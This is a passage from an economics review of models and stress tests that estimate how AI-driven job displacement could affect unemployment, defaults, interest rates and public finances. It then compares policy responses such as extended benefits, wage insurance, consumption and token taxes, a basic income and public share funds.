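AI capability stops changing when the gain from learning equals the loss from going stale. The long-run employment rate then equals the rate of going stale divided by the learning rate. If AI would learn 10 percent a year with everyone at work, 80 percent of people end up employed when it loses 8 percent a year, and 90 percent when it loses 9 percent.

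Faster re-employment does not change that long-run figure, because AI would learn more from the additional workers and then replace more of them. This odd result comes from assuming that AI learns only from employed workers, and it would not hold for a system that learns from its own experiments. The model also leaves out shortfalls in demand, so the 23 percent excludes jobs lost through weaker spending. With other plausible inputs, Wang and Wong find several possible outcomes, including one in which employment eventually rises.

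Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, gets anything from moderate unemployment to a collapse in work from the same technology. This agent-based simulation follows 2,000 households for 600 periods. Robots take over routine work and AI takes over office work, until machines do at least 95 percent of the tasks in each. Unemployment then depends roughly on:

unemployment = pass-through × (share of workers displaced − share reabsorbed by new tasks)

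The pass-through is the fraction of lost work that leaves people jobless instead of reducing everyone's pay. If displacement exceeds reinstatement by half the workforce, a pass-through of 0.1 gives unemployment of 5 percent, 0.3 gives 15 percent and 0.5 gives 25 percent. In the simulation itself, unemployment settles between 10 and 20 percent when new tasks offset much of the displacement and the pass-through is moderate. It approaches half the workforce when no new tasks appear and the pass-through is high. Wossnig calls the pass-through the least well-supported of the parameters added for jobs and trade, and varying it from 0.1 to 0.5 changes unemployment by more than 20 percentage points.

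The simulation cannot show a slump, because it assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can. It also has no banks or credit. The total wage bill stays the same when unemployment rises, because the remaining workers share it. At 15 percent unemployment, they would each earn about 18 percent more than if everyone worked. So the lost wages that start the chain in the running example never appear.

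### Who saves, and who ends up owning the machines

In Benzell and colleagues' overlapping-generations model, "Robots Are Us", one fall in wages leads to others because savings from wages fund the next generation's equipment. Suppose new software reduces wages by 10 percent, the young always save the same share of their pay, and wages are proportional to the cube root of equipment per worker. The next generation inherits 10 percent less equipment, which lowers its wages by another 3 to 4 percent. The generation after that inherits even less. Wages eventually settle about 15 percent below their original level.

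In the Benzell simulation described earlier, the stock of equipment eventually falls by 65 percent, while in Wossnig's it grows from about 2.9 times annual output to between 8 and 10 times. The results differ mainly because of who saves. In the Benzell simulation, investment depends on wages. Wossnig's households spend 85 cents of each dollar of labour income but only 35 cents of each dollar of capital income, and most of the rest pays for new machines. Wossnig's assumption fits today's AI companies better, because they finance data centres from profits and borrowing. That financing also makes a shortage of equipment unlikely in the next few years. However, Wossnig's assumption means that saving by owners can never cause unsold goods.

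Rich owners may live abroad. In Wossnig's main case, foreign companies own the AI and charge licence fees equal to about 13 percent of the country's output. They use the fees to buy local companies and eventually own about 70 percent of the country's capital. If they instead spend all the fees on the country's exports, they end up owning none of its capital, but domestic investment is lower and output is only about three-quarters of its level in the main case.

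This is relevant to the $90 billion that AI suppliers receive in the running example. Money paid to a foreign supplier can come back into the country as a purchase of shares, which supports share prices but doesn't bring new customers to the shops where displaced workers used to spend their wages.

The 13 percent is the weakest number in this part of the model because it depends on AI companies being able to charge far more than their costs permanently, and Wossnig notes that the leading ones still lose money. If free models let competitors offer the same service, the fees shrink and the foreign takeover stops. But the fees could approach half of output if AI companies gain more power over prices and take over whole lines of business.

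The simulation has no lenders who can refuse to lend, which also limits what it can show about government finances. In it, a state that pays everyone a basic income but taxes income at only 15 percent ends up with debts of about 420 times annual output per person, yet still borrows at 2 percent.

### From lost wages to losses on loans and shares

Stress tests usually start with a given number of job losses and work out the financial damage. They are easier to follow than full simulations, but they may count a loss without the matching gain.

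*Modeling ghost GDP*, a working paper from the Predistribution Initiative, a non-profit that works with investors, sets out four US scenarios with unemployment of 4.4, 10, 15 and 20 percent. In these scenarios, job losses and lower-paid gig work reduce consumer spending, which hurts lenders, companies, investors and the government. The table shows the mildest and most severe scenarios.

| | Light | Aggressive |
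|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.4% | 20% |
| Fall in GDP | 1.0% | 11.5% |
| Household defaults | $133–153 billion | $731–963 billion |
| Corporate defaults | $283 billion | $920 billion–$1.1 trillion |
| Fall in share prices | 20–25% | 83–96% |
| Fall in federal revenue | 2.6% | 17.4% |

The light scenario has no net job losses, but 16 million people move into insecure work and lose a total of about $160 billion in wages. GDP falls by 1 percent, or roughly $315 billion, almost $2 for each dollar of lost wages. In the running example, total spending falls by 44 cents per dollar of lost wages, even before owners and AI suppliers spend anything. Employers in the light scenario also keep the $160 billion they no longer pay in wages, and some of it would support investment or lower prices.

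Shares account for more than nine-tenths of the headline total, $15 trillion to $72 trillion of "value at risk", in both scenarios shown. The assumed fall in share prices, 83 to 96 percent, is hard to defend. The Federal Reserve's stress test pairs unemployment of 10 percent with a 58 percent fall. The assumed fall would match or exceed the crash of the Great Depression, when US output fell by more than a quarter, even though many employers would be saving money on wages. The figures for defaults and tax revenue are more useful, though they too depend on how far spending falls.

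Chen's *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (March 2026) also connects lost wages to defaults. In November 2026, a different paper, Meng and Chen's study of what null results rule out, replaced it under the same preprint entry. The replacement does not show that the earlier calculations were wrong, but they are better read as a withdrawn argument than as a current estimate.

One of those calculations assumes that the top fifth of earners account for 47 to 65 percent of consumption, and that they would cut their spending by 10 percent if they lost 10 percent of their income. Total consumption would then fall by 4.7 to 6.5 percent. If they covered half of the loss from savings, it would fall by 2.4 to 3.3 percent.

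Another gives a borrower's chance of default:

chance of default = Φ(−ln(income ÷ debt payments) ÷ income volatility)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. With volatility of 0.2, a borrower whose income is 1.5 times debt payments has a 2.1 percent chance of default. That chance rises to 18 percent if income falls by 20 percent, and to 40 percent if income falls by 30 percent. The last 10 points of lost income therefore add more default risk than the first 20.

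In the formula, the chance of default depends almost entirely on whether the worker finds another job. The household in the running example takes home $70,000 and owes lenders $28,000 a year. If the worker finds a job at $75,000, take-home pay is still 1.9 times the debt payments and the chance of default is below 0.1 percent. If the household receives only $15,000 in benefits that year, the chance of default is above 99 percent. Real households fall between these extremes because the formula leaves out their savings, partners with jobs and homes they can sell.

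The March paper itself was cautious about predicting a national mortgage crisis. It said such a crisis would require income losses that were permanent, hit many similar borrowers together, and left them unable to renegotiate their loans. It noted that Detroit's house prices fell by 40 percent when its car industry declined, and that such a local collapse need not spread across the country.

### What experts expected without a simulation

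The IMF's December 2025 scenario exercise, held with the University of Virginia, covered more of these links than any of the models above, but it recorded expert judgement rather than running a simulation. Roughly 50 participants, working in six small groups, first assumed no change in government policy, then considered how governments might respond.

| | Slow, uneven adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
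| Jobs | Licences and unions protect older workers; younger workers lose out and some stop looking | Broad job losses, with gains for some highly skilled workers |
| Prices | Uncertain | Uncertain, with stronger forces in both directions |
| Defaults | Investors lose faith in AI in 2027, and firms with data-centre debt struggle | Households default too, and banks with many consumer loans suffer |
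| Public finances | Gradual, lasting pressure | Wage taxes shrink quickly while the need for benefits grows |

Besides being slower, the slow path included the loss of investor confidence in 2027. The organisers wrote this in before the discussion began, so it was an assumption rather than a prediction by the participants. Both paths also assumed that AI would match human experts within five years, so the exercise did not test what would happen if the technology itself improved more slowly.

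Barhoumi and colleagues report few numbers from the discussions, so readers cannot check whether the judgements are consistent. For example, participants expected consumption to weaken and output to rise, which is possible only if investment, exports or government spending grows enough to make up the difference. Still, experts can think of dangers that a model's builder left out. These participants expected AI-driven trading to push many investors into the same bets, and banks to struggle to value collateral that might soon be obsolete.

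### If displaced workers find jobs faster or slower

The running example assumes that nobody finds work for a year. The next table relaxes that assumption and continues the automation for five years, at 250,000 jobs a month. It assumes that workers who find a new job earn $75,000 and never lose a job to AI again. Their pay cut is close to the lasting loss that Jacobson and colleagues measured in Pennsylvania. Wage losses are annual rates at the end of the fifth year, and the table leaves out the effects of weaker spending.

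| Chance of finding a job each month | Still out of work | Wages lost by people out of work | Wages lost by people in lower-paid jobs | Total wages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (the usual US rate) | 1.0 million | $100 billion | $350 billion | $450 billion |
| 12% | 2.1 million | $210 billion | $320 billion | $530 billion |
| 6% | 4.1 million | $410 billion | $270 billion | $680 billion |
| 3% | 7.0 million | $700 billion | $200 billion | $900 billion |
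| 0% | 15 million | $1,500 billion | $0 | $1,500 billion |

At the usual job-finding rate, unemployment rises by only about 0.6 percentage points, yet workers lose $450 billion a year, more than three-quarters of it from lower pay in new jobs. A simulation that counts a rehired worker as fully recovered would leave out that part. The size of the pay cut is uncertain. Davis and von Wachter found a long-run loss of 10 percent after layoffs in good times. With a pay cut of that size, the total in the first row would drop to about $240 billion.

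The table also assumes that the chance of finding work stays the same however many people are looking. Suppose instead that employers have only 200,000 suitable openings a month for displaced workers. The number out of work then grows by 50,000 every month, reaches three million after five years and keeps growing. With 250,000 openings, it would not grow. This is the simplest form of a tipping point. Locating it requires comparing the number of jobs AI removes with the number of openings those workers could fill, and nobody yet measures either well.

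### The data these models need

The first need is to measure how much work AI does in each occupation, including work that AI agents do alone, alongside employment in that occupation. Meng and Chen show that without this measure of AI's work, even a precise employment figure is little help in measuring displacement. Barhoumi and colleagues also call for near-real-time data on AI investment, prices and use.

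Researchers also need to follow displaced workers for several years, linking the reason for each layoff to later pay, savings and missed loan payments. They could then measure how much lost work leads to unemployment and how much to lower wages, the split that affects Wossnig's results most. Bank records like those Ganong and Noel used could supply some of this data if researchers added each borrower's occupation.

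Modellers also need company accounts that show how much of AI suppliers' revenue becomes profit and how much leaves the country. Wossnig has not yet matched the simulation to AI companies' profit margins or to foreign investment. How easily equipment can replace workers across the whole economy also matters. In one of Wossnig's tests, it accounted for almost all of the variation in the government's finances.

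Even good data from 2026 would come from an economy with low unemployment, so they could not show how employers, lenders and frightened households behave when millions of people with the same skills look for work at once. Modellers can test their assumptions about that behaviour only against the past, for example by checking whether a model given data from 2000 reproduces what happened to American factory towns after Chinese imports grew.

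## What central banks and budgets could do

A central bank usually fights a slump by cutting its interest rate. Loans become cheaper, so companies build more and households buy more homes and cars. Share and house prices tend to rise, which encourages owners to spend, and a weaker currency helps exporters. In the running example, spending falls $37 billion short if AI suppliers and those they pay spend only half their revenue at home. A rate cut would close the gap if it led other people and firms to spend and invest that much more.

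Displaced workers gain little directly from an interest-rate cut, because few lenders will refinance a mortgage for someone without a salary. They benefit mainly if the cut creates jobs they can do. Automation also makes it harder for central banks to cut rates far enough, at first because of inflation and later because of the lower bound on rates.

### Inflation first, the lower bound later

Real wages (wages after inflation) depend on how much each worker produces and how much of it workers receive:

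real wage = labour share × output per worker

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the labour share falls from 60 to 58.5 percent in the first year, a 2.5 percent drop, but output per worker rises by less than half a percent. Firms then employ everyone only if real wages fall by about 2.2 percent.

Employers rarely cut money wages. With money wages unchanged, real wages can fall by 2.2 percent only if prices rise by about as much. A central bank that allows no inflation has to keep interest rates high, and according to the model's equations, about 4 percent of jobs disappear in the first year. Later, the new equipment raises output per worker enough for inflation to drop slightly below target.

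Kevin Warsh, now chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued before taking office that AI would hold prices down by raising productivity. That could still happen. If AI raised output per worker by more than 2.5 percent in the first year, real wages would not have to fall. In the model, inflation comes from technology that replaces many workers but at first adds little to output.

The zero lower bound on interest rates matters later, because the natural interest rate rises at first as firms invest heavily, then falls below its old level as workers have less to spend. Its final level of 4.7 percent in the basic model is the return on equipment, and safe bonds pay much less. When Fornaro and Wolf assume a gap of five percentage points, the bond rate starts at about 0.5 percent and would have to go below zero to keep everyone employed. The central bank cannot cut the rate below zero, so output, employment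 and investment all fall short.

### One interest rate for two kinds of work

A rate cut raises spending everywhere, including in industries already at full capacity. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, models an economy in which AI enters only one sector, which accounts for 30 percent of spending and jobs. Workers cannot change sector at first, and employers cannot cut money wages.

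The paper compares AI that makes workers more productive with AI that takes over their tasks, sizing each change so that both would raise output by the same amount at full employment. In both cases, firms in the AI sector need fewer workers. When the central bank cuts its rate, 30 cents of each extra dollar of spending goes to the AI sector and helps restore jobs there. The other 70 cents goes to the sector without AI, which is already at full employment and can only raise its prices.

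| | AI makes workers more productive | AI takes over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate before AI | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Rate that restores full employment in the AI sector | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Price rise in the other sector at that rate | 1.4% | 3.3% |

Over the range where the central bank faces this conflict, lowering the unemployment rate by one percentage point raises inflation by about two points. When AI takes over tasks, the interest rate cut needed is 3.3 points, which is also too large for a central bank whose rate starts at 3 percent.

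If workers can change sectors at no cost, the required rate cut shrinks from 3.3 percentage points to about one. Retraining therefore makes rate cuts more effective. But Fan finds that AI threatens occupations with similar skills, which suggests that moving will be difficult. Brault and colleagues also warn that low rates may delay these moves by keeping people in jobs that will disappear anyway.

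Overall inflation can be a poor guide to the problem. When AI makes workers more productive, prices fall in the AI sector. If that sector makes up 70 percent of the economy, full employment and zero overall inflation can occur together while prices in the other sector rise. A central bank would need price figures for each sector to notice the strain.

Households in the model pool their income, so it leaves out the lost spending that is central to the running example. If displaced accountants spent less at restaurants and garages, those businesses would also have spare capacity, and lower interest rates could revive them with little inflation. The conflict is therefore worst when AI causes unemployment without weakening demand elsewhere. The case for cutting rates is much stronger in a general slump like the one Fornaro and Wolf describe.

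Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook raised similar concerns in a February speech (Federal Reserve, 2026). Cook said that in a productivity boom, higher unemployment "may not indicate increased slack", and that rate cuts might not reduce it without adding to inflation. Cook thought education and workforce policy might be better suited to reducing it. According to Kitco's *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise* (2026), Cook also thought the investment boom might raise the natural rate of interest for a while. Newsquawk's *Fed's Cook (voter) says neutral rate could fall over time* adds that the rate could later fall if the transition widens income inequality, the same sequence as in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

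A week earlier, in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) described a labour market that was stabilising after a year of almost no job creation. According to a summary by investingLive, Barr saw little evidence that AI was raising unemployment and thought the AI boom was unlikely to bring lower interest rates. Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) reports that in the mildest of Barr's three scenarios, adoption is gradual enough to avoid widespread joblessness.

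*Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that by November inflation was accelerating and many Federal Reserve officials favoured further rate increases. Many of them blamed data-centre construction for part of the rise in prices. Warsh warned that AI could cause widespread job losses, or a slowdown if investors' hopes were disappointed, but did not mention inflation. If a wave of layoffs came soon, the Federal Reserve would therefore be more worried about inflation than about the lower bound on interest rates.

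### Directing money to displaced workers

Unlike a central bank, a government can send money to the people who lost their wages. The table compares the main options. Benefits, wage insurance and public jobs cover the three million workers in the running example, while the other measures cover the whole country.

| Measure | What it supports first | How fast it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six more months of unemployment benefits | Displaced workers' spending and loan payments | Within weeks of a new law | $45 billion, once |
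| Wage insurance | Income of people in worse-paid new jobs | After they find work | $37.5 billion a year |
| 5 percent wage subsidy | Hiring and workers' income | Lowers costs at once; hiring follows | About $700 billion a year |
| Ending payroll taxes | Hiring and workers' income | Lowers costs at once; hiring follows | About $1.8 trillion a year |
| Public jobs at $40,000 | Employment and pay | Months or longer | $120 billion a year, plus equipment and supervision |
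| Basic income of $15,000 | Everyone's income | Weeks for one payment, much longer for a permanent scheme | Over $5 trillion a year |

Paying benefits for longer supports spending and delays loan defaults. Another six months at the same rate would let the single-earner household described earlier pay all its bills for a full year and would delay its mortgage default from the eleventh month to the fifteenth. The extra payments would also arrive as savings ran out, when households would otherwise have to cut spending most.

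The usual objection to extending unemployment benefits is that people search less hard while benefits last. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that job seekers search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits near an end, but also research showing that benefits should be more generous when jobs are scarce. If 100 people compete for 50 vacancies, more effort by one applicant mostly changes who gets the job. Governments could also require people on extended benefits to train or look for work.

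Wage insurance helps displaced workers whose new jobs pay less than their old ones, which unemployment benefits don't do. Because payments start only when someone returns to work, it also gives people a reason to take a job. But it seems unfair to some people that two colleagues on the same salary should receive different amounts because one used to earn more. A bigger difficulty would be deciding which layoffs AI caused, so Dynan and colleagues suggest relying instead on signs such as a mass layoff or a shrinking occupation.

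Training has a mixed record. As a share of GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth of what the average advanced economy does on training and employment services. Dynan and colleagues report that the most successful programmes screen applicants, teach skills for industries that are hiring locally and help participants with practical problems. Short courses are safer because AI may change the target job before a student finishes a long one.

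### What the payments of 2020 and 2021 did

The pandemic provides recent evidence on large emergency payments. US unemployment rose to nearly 15 percent in April 2020. Congress added $600 a week to state unemployment benefits until the end of July and extended benefits to gig workers. It also sent most adults three payments during 2020 and 2021, of up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400.

Disposable income rose in 2020 despite the job losses. JPMorgan Chase account records showed that people receiving the extra benefits spent more than before the pandemic, whereas spending ordinarily falls as soon as people are laid off. They cut back when the $600 supplement ended. Households as a whole saved much of the money, partly because many shops and restaurants were closed, and the saving rate briefly exceeded 30 percent. These savings continued to support spending long after the payments arrived.

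The share of household debt that was overdue also fell, from 4.7 percent at the end of 2019 to 2.7 percent two years later, according to the New York Fed. The payments account for only part of the drop, because the government also let millions of people pause their mortgage and student loan payments, and lenders generally reported those loans as current.

US consumer prices then rose by 7 percent during 2021, and annual inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022. Economists at the San Francisco Fed estimated in 2022 that government support had added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard later attributed most of the early surge to energy and food prices and to shortages. These findings are partly compatible, because government support raised demand for goods that factories and ports could not supply.

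Support for displaced workers would probably be less inflationary than pandemic aid, because automation raises what the economy can produce, while the pandemic closed businesses. The sums could also be much smaller. Paying three million people an extra $600 a week for a year would cost about $94 billion, compared with roughly $1.5 trillion in direct payments and federal unemployment aid during the pandemic. Prices could still rise for things AI does not make more plentiful, such as housing, as they do in the Bank of Canada model for the sector AI does not affect.

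Most people laid off in spring 2020 also expected to return to the same kind of work, so the episode shows how well payments support people through a temporary layoff, but not how people spend when their occupation has disappeared. It exposed weak benefit administration too, and Dynan and colleagues want better systems so that benefit offices can handle a surge of claims with fewer errors and less fraud.

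### Job subsidies, payroll taxes and public jobs

A wage subsidy addresses both of the central bank's problems in Fornaro and Wolf's model. It lowers the cost of labour without cutting pay, so real wages need not fall and prices need not rise. It also gives workers more to spend, which helps when interest rates are already at zero. A subsidy of about 2 percent would cover the first-year fall in real wages, and one of 5 percent would keep workers' share of income at 60 percent after automation is complete.

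The subsidy has to be funded by people who would otherwise spend little of the money. In the model, owners pay for it through a tax that does not depend on how much they invest. If workers paid for it, it would raise demand much less. Even with this tax, the subsidy slightly reduces investment at full employment, because workers buy more and the central bank responds by raising interest rates. In a slump, the subsidy increases investment, because firms with more customers have more reason to invest.

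Cutting payroll taxes is the simplest way to deliver a subsidy, since employers already file the returns. Ending these taxes would lower the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 percent, according to Dynan and colleagues. Congress would have to pay for Social Security and Medicare from other revenue, which could weaken political support for programmes that people feel they have earned.

Neither measure would save the jobs in the running example. AI does a $100,000 job for $30,000, so a subsidy would have to exceed $70,000 per job before the employer preferred to keep the worker. A 5 percent subsidy instead encourages other employers to hire, and most of its cost goes on jobs that would exist anyway. The subsidy therefore suits a broad fall in the labour share better than a sudden wave of layoffs in a few occupations.

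Governments can also employ people directly. During the Great Depression, the Works Progress Administration and the Civilian Conservation Corps each employed about 3 million people, when the US labour force was about 50 million. Dynan and colleagues doubt that construction could absorb so many people today, because it now depends on skilled workers and heavy equipment. They see more potential for jobs in caring for children and older people, which needs little equipment and which many families cannot afford.

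Public jobs provide purpose and social contact as well as pay. In a survey of 12,000 Americans cited by Dynan and colleagues, 39 percent chose guaranteed public jobs as the best source of income if machines did almost all paid work, and 31 percent chose a universal cash payment. But recruiting millions of people and organising their supervision takes a long time, and a former accountant may not want to be a carer or may not be suited to the work. Temporary benefits are a better choice if private hiring will recover within a year.

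### A basic income

A basic income goes to everyone, so it reaches gig workers, people who have given up looking for work and graduates who never found a first job, whom unemployment insurance may miss. Governments wouldn't have to decide whether AI caused someone's loss. A basic income would also support demand if owners paid for it, since moving a dollar from owners to workers in the running example raises spending by 50 cents.

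Dynan and colleagues estimate that giving every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. The three million displaced workers would receive $45 billion of that, less than 1 percent, so this is a very expensive way to help them. The gross cost overstates the burden, because many people would pay back some or all of their $15,000 in tax. An extra consumption tax of about 23 percent would cover the payments if people's spending stayed the same, and those who spent less than average would receive more than they paid in extra tax.

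Some basic income proposals would save money by abolishing other benefits. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that a basic income would direct more money to childless working-age adults without disabilities than existing programmes do. Poor families could lose out unless total spending rose a great deal. Evidence from other cash payments suggests that recipients work somewhat less, but most of those payments were smaller than $15,000 a year or were made long ago.

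The case for the payments is stronger if AI permanently removes a large share of paid work. People working less would then be a minor concern, and profits would be large enough to finance the payments. In the IMF's slow scenario, or even after one bad year like the one in the running example, targeted benefits do more for each dollar.

### Taxing consumption as wages shrink

To fund permanent support, governments need revenue that holds up when wages fall. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the necessary tax reforms into two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still consume most of what it produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems also use much of the output to expand.

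Their model shows how far taxes on labour can stretch. The most that such taxes can raise, as a share of GDP, is:

maximum revenue = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people change their working hours when take-home pay changes. If ε is 0.5, a government could raise at most 46 percent of GDP with a labour share of 60 percent, and at most 26 percent with a labour share of 30 percent. Raising 26 percent of GDP, about what all US taxes raise today, would require a tax rate on wages of 87 percent. With a labour share of 10 percent, the limit is less than 10 percent of GDP.

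Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely mainly on consumption taxes in the first stage. Everyone pays them when they spend, whether the money comes from wages, profits or old savings. A constant 25 percent consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages and on all existing wealth. A constant consumption tax does not reduce the reward for saving, because someone who invests money and spends it later faces the same rate as someone who spends it now. Raising all current US revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5 percent.

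A consumption tax can lose revenue during a sudden shift from wages to profits, because owners may wait years to spend their gains. In the running example, a 25 percent tax would collect about $3 billion more from owners, who spend an extra $17 billion, but about $20 billion less from displaced workers, who spend $99 billion less. Introducing or raising the tax during a slump would also raise prices for shoppers when sales were already weak. Both problems are reasons to set up the tax early and raise the rate gradually, with payments to poorer households.

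In the second stage, an AI system could sell its services and spend everything it earns on more chips and power stations. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such a system to harvesting a forest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on the system's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If the system had grown from $100 billion to $120 billion in a year, the government would take nearly $5 billion. In a variant where people value a steadier standard of living more highly, the rate is about 11 percent. No economy is close to this stage, so the figures illustrate the trade-off and are not a guide to current tax rates.

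### Taxes on robots, computing power and tokens

Several popular proposals would tax AI directly. Korinek and Lockwood judge each by whether it falls on equipment or on what people consume.

A tax on robots or computing hardware discourages investment that makes the economy more productive, so they would generally save it for the second stage. A tax on tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process and AI companies charge for) can work in the first stage, but only if it applies to final consumers. A family would pay tax on its chatbot subscription, but a law firm would not pay it on AI used to draft contracts, because the firm's clients already pay tax on the finished service. The same applies to taxes on digital services and on robots that clean homes. Governments could collect all these consumer taxes through a value added tax.

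Under this rule, the token tax would not apply to any of the $90 billion in the running example, since employers are businesses. The government would collect the revenue only later, when consumers bought the employers' products.

Taxes meant to change behaviour are an exception. Korinek and Lockwood note that taxing machines that replace workers could steer inventors towards tools that make workers more useful, provided it is hard to compensate the losers directly. The automation tax proposed by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also aims to change firms' choices. Steering stops being useful once AI has made most labour nearly worthless, because little of labour's value is left to protect.

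### Public ownership of shares

A government could also own shares in the companies that profit from automation. Korinek and Lockwood see a public investment fund as insurance. If AI has less effect than expected, the fund earns ordinary returns, and if AI shifts income from wages to profits, the fund's income rises as tax revenue from wages falls. Buying shares at market price also does not discourage investment the way a tax on ordinary returns does.

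The fund would have to be large to replace the lost taxes. In the running example, employers' after-tax profits rise by $168 billion, and the net tax loss is up to $48 billion. A fund that owned 5 percent of those companies would earn about $8 billion of the added profit. It would need to own almost 29 percent to cover the full $48 billion.

The fund would also have to buy early, because once investors expect higher profits, share prices reflect them and a new buyer earns only a normal return. Much of an AI company's growth in value may also come before its shares are publicly traded. Dynan and colleagues point out that buying private stakes early would be complex and bring some conspicuous losses. If the government borrowed to buy shares, taxpayers would be making a leveraged bet on the stock market. The fund would insure against mass displacement, but in an AI crash it would lose value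 just as capital gains tax revenue fell.

Owning company shares has some advantages over raising profit taxes. Companies try hard to reduce their tax bills but want to increase payments to shareholders, and a future Congress might find it harder to give away shares than to cut a tax rate. The main political risk is that officials would use the fund to favour certain companies. Giving shares to individuals avoids some of that risk, but people could sell them early or invest badly. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss voluntary "windfall clauses", in which AI companies promise to share exceptional profits, though governments cannot rely on these when setting budgets.

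### Lost investment and capital moving abroad

Higher taxes on capital can reduce the investment that the gains from automation depend on. For example, an investor who requires an 8 percent return would fund a $100 million data centre that earns $10 million a year. A 30 percent tax on that income would leave $7 million, or 7 percent, and the investor would cancel the project.

The result changes if the investor can deduct the full cost immediately from other taxable income. The deduction saves $30 million in tax, so the investor puts in only $70 million and still earns $7 million, or 10 percent. The government in effect pays 30 percent of the cost in return for 30 percent of the income. Korinek and Lockwood explain that such a tax raises revenue only from returns above what investors require. To work properly, the tax must also refund companies that make losses, and it must not let companies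 deduct interest, because deducting both equipment and interest can turn the tax into a subsidy.

This distinction is especially important in a slump caused by weak demand, because investment is one of the few things that can replace workers' lost spending. In the boom that Fornaro and Wolf describe, a tax that prevented the build-up of equipment would remove much of the growth meant to pay for supporting displaced workers.

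Capital can also leave the country. A government that taxes profits heavily when its neighbours don't may lose revenue and data centres to them, so Dynan and colleagues see a case for international coordination. Consumption taxes are less exposed to this risk because they depend on where customers live.

### Measures that suit both slow and fast displacement

A government that acts on a forecast of mass displacement risks spending money on a crisis that never comes, but waiting risks acting too late. Dynan and colleagues note that much of the policy debate about Chinese imports began only after the damage to workers and towns had become entrenched. If income moves to a small group of owners, they may also gain enough political influence to block later reforms.

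The safest measures cost little to prepare and pay out only if people lose income. Modern benefit systems and longer benefits when jobs are scarce fit this description whether displacement is slow or fast, and they would also help in an ordinary recession. Wage insurance fits it too. In a slow transition it supports people who accept lower pay, and in a fast one it prevents some of the lasting fall in spending after people return to work for less. Training helps mainly when displacement is slow enough that the jobs people train for still exist when they finish.

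Gradually shifting some taxes from payroll to consumption would also make sense on either path. A public share fund is more speculative, but keeping it small would limit the loss if AI fell short of expectations. Large public job programmes and a full basic income are harder to justify before there is evidence of lasting mass unemployment, because they are expensive and governments have limited room for permanent new borrowing.

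Dynan and colleagues suggest writing automatic triggers into law. Displaced workers could receive extra help once unemployment has stayed above a set level, and the government could start buying company stock once capital's share of income passes a threshold. Both indicators can mislead. Unemployment can stay low while displaced workers earn less in new jobs, and capital's share can reach a record, as it recently did, without clear evidence that AI is responsible. A trigger based on employment and total pay would detect more of the lost wages, including those of people who have stopped looking for work.
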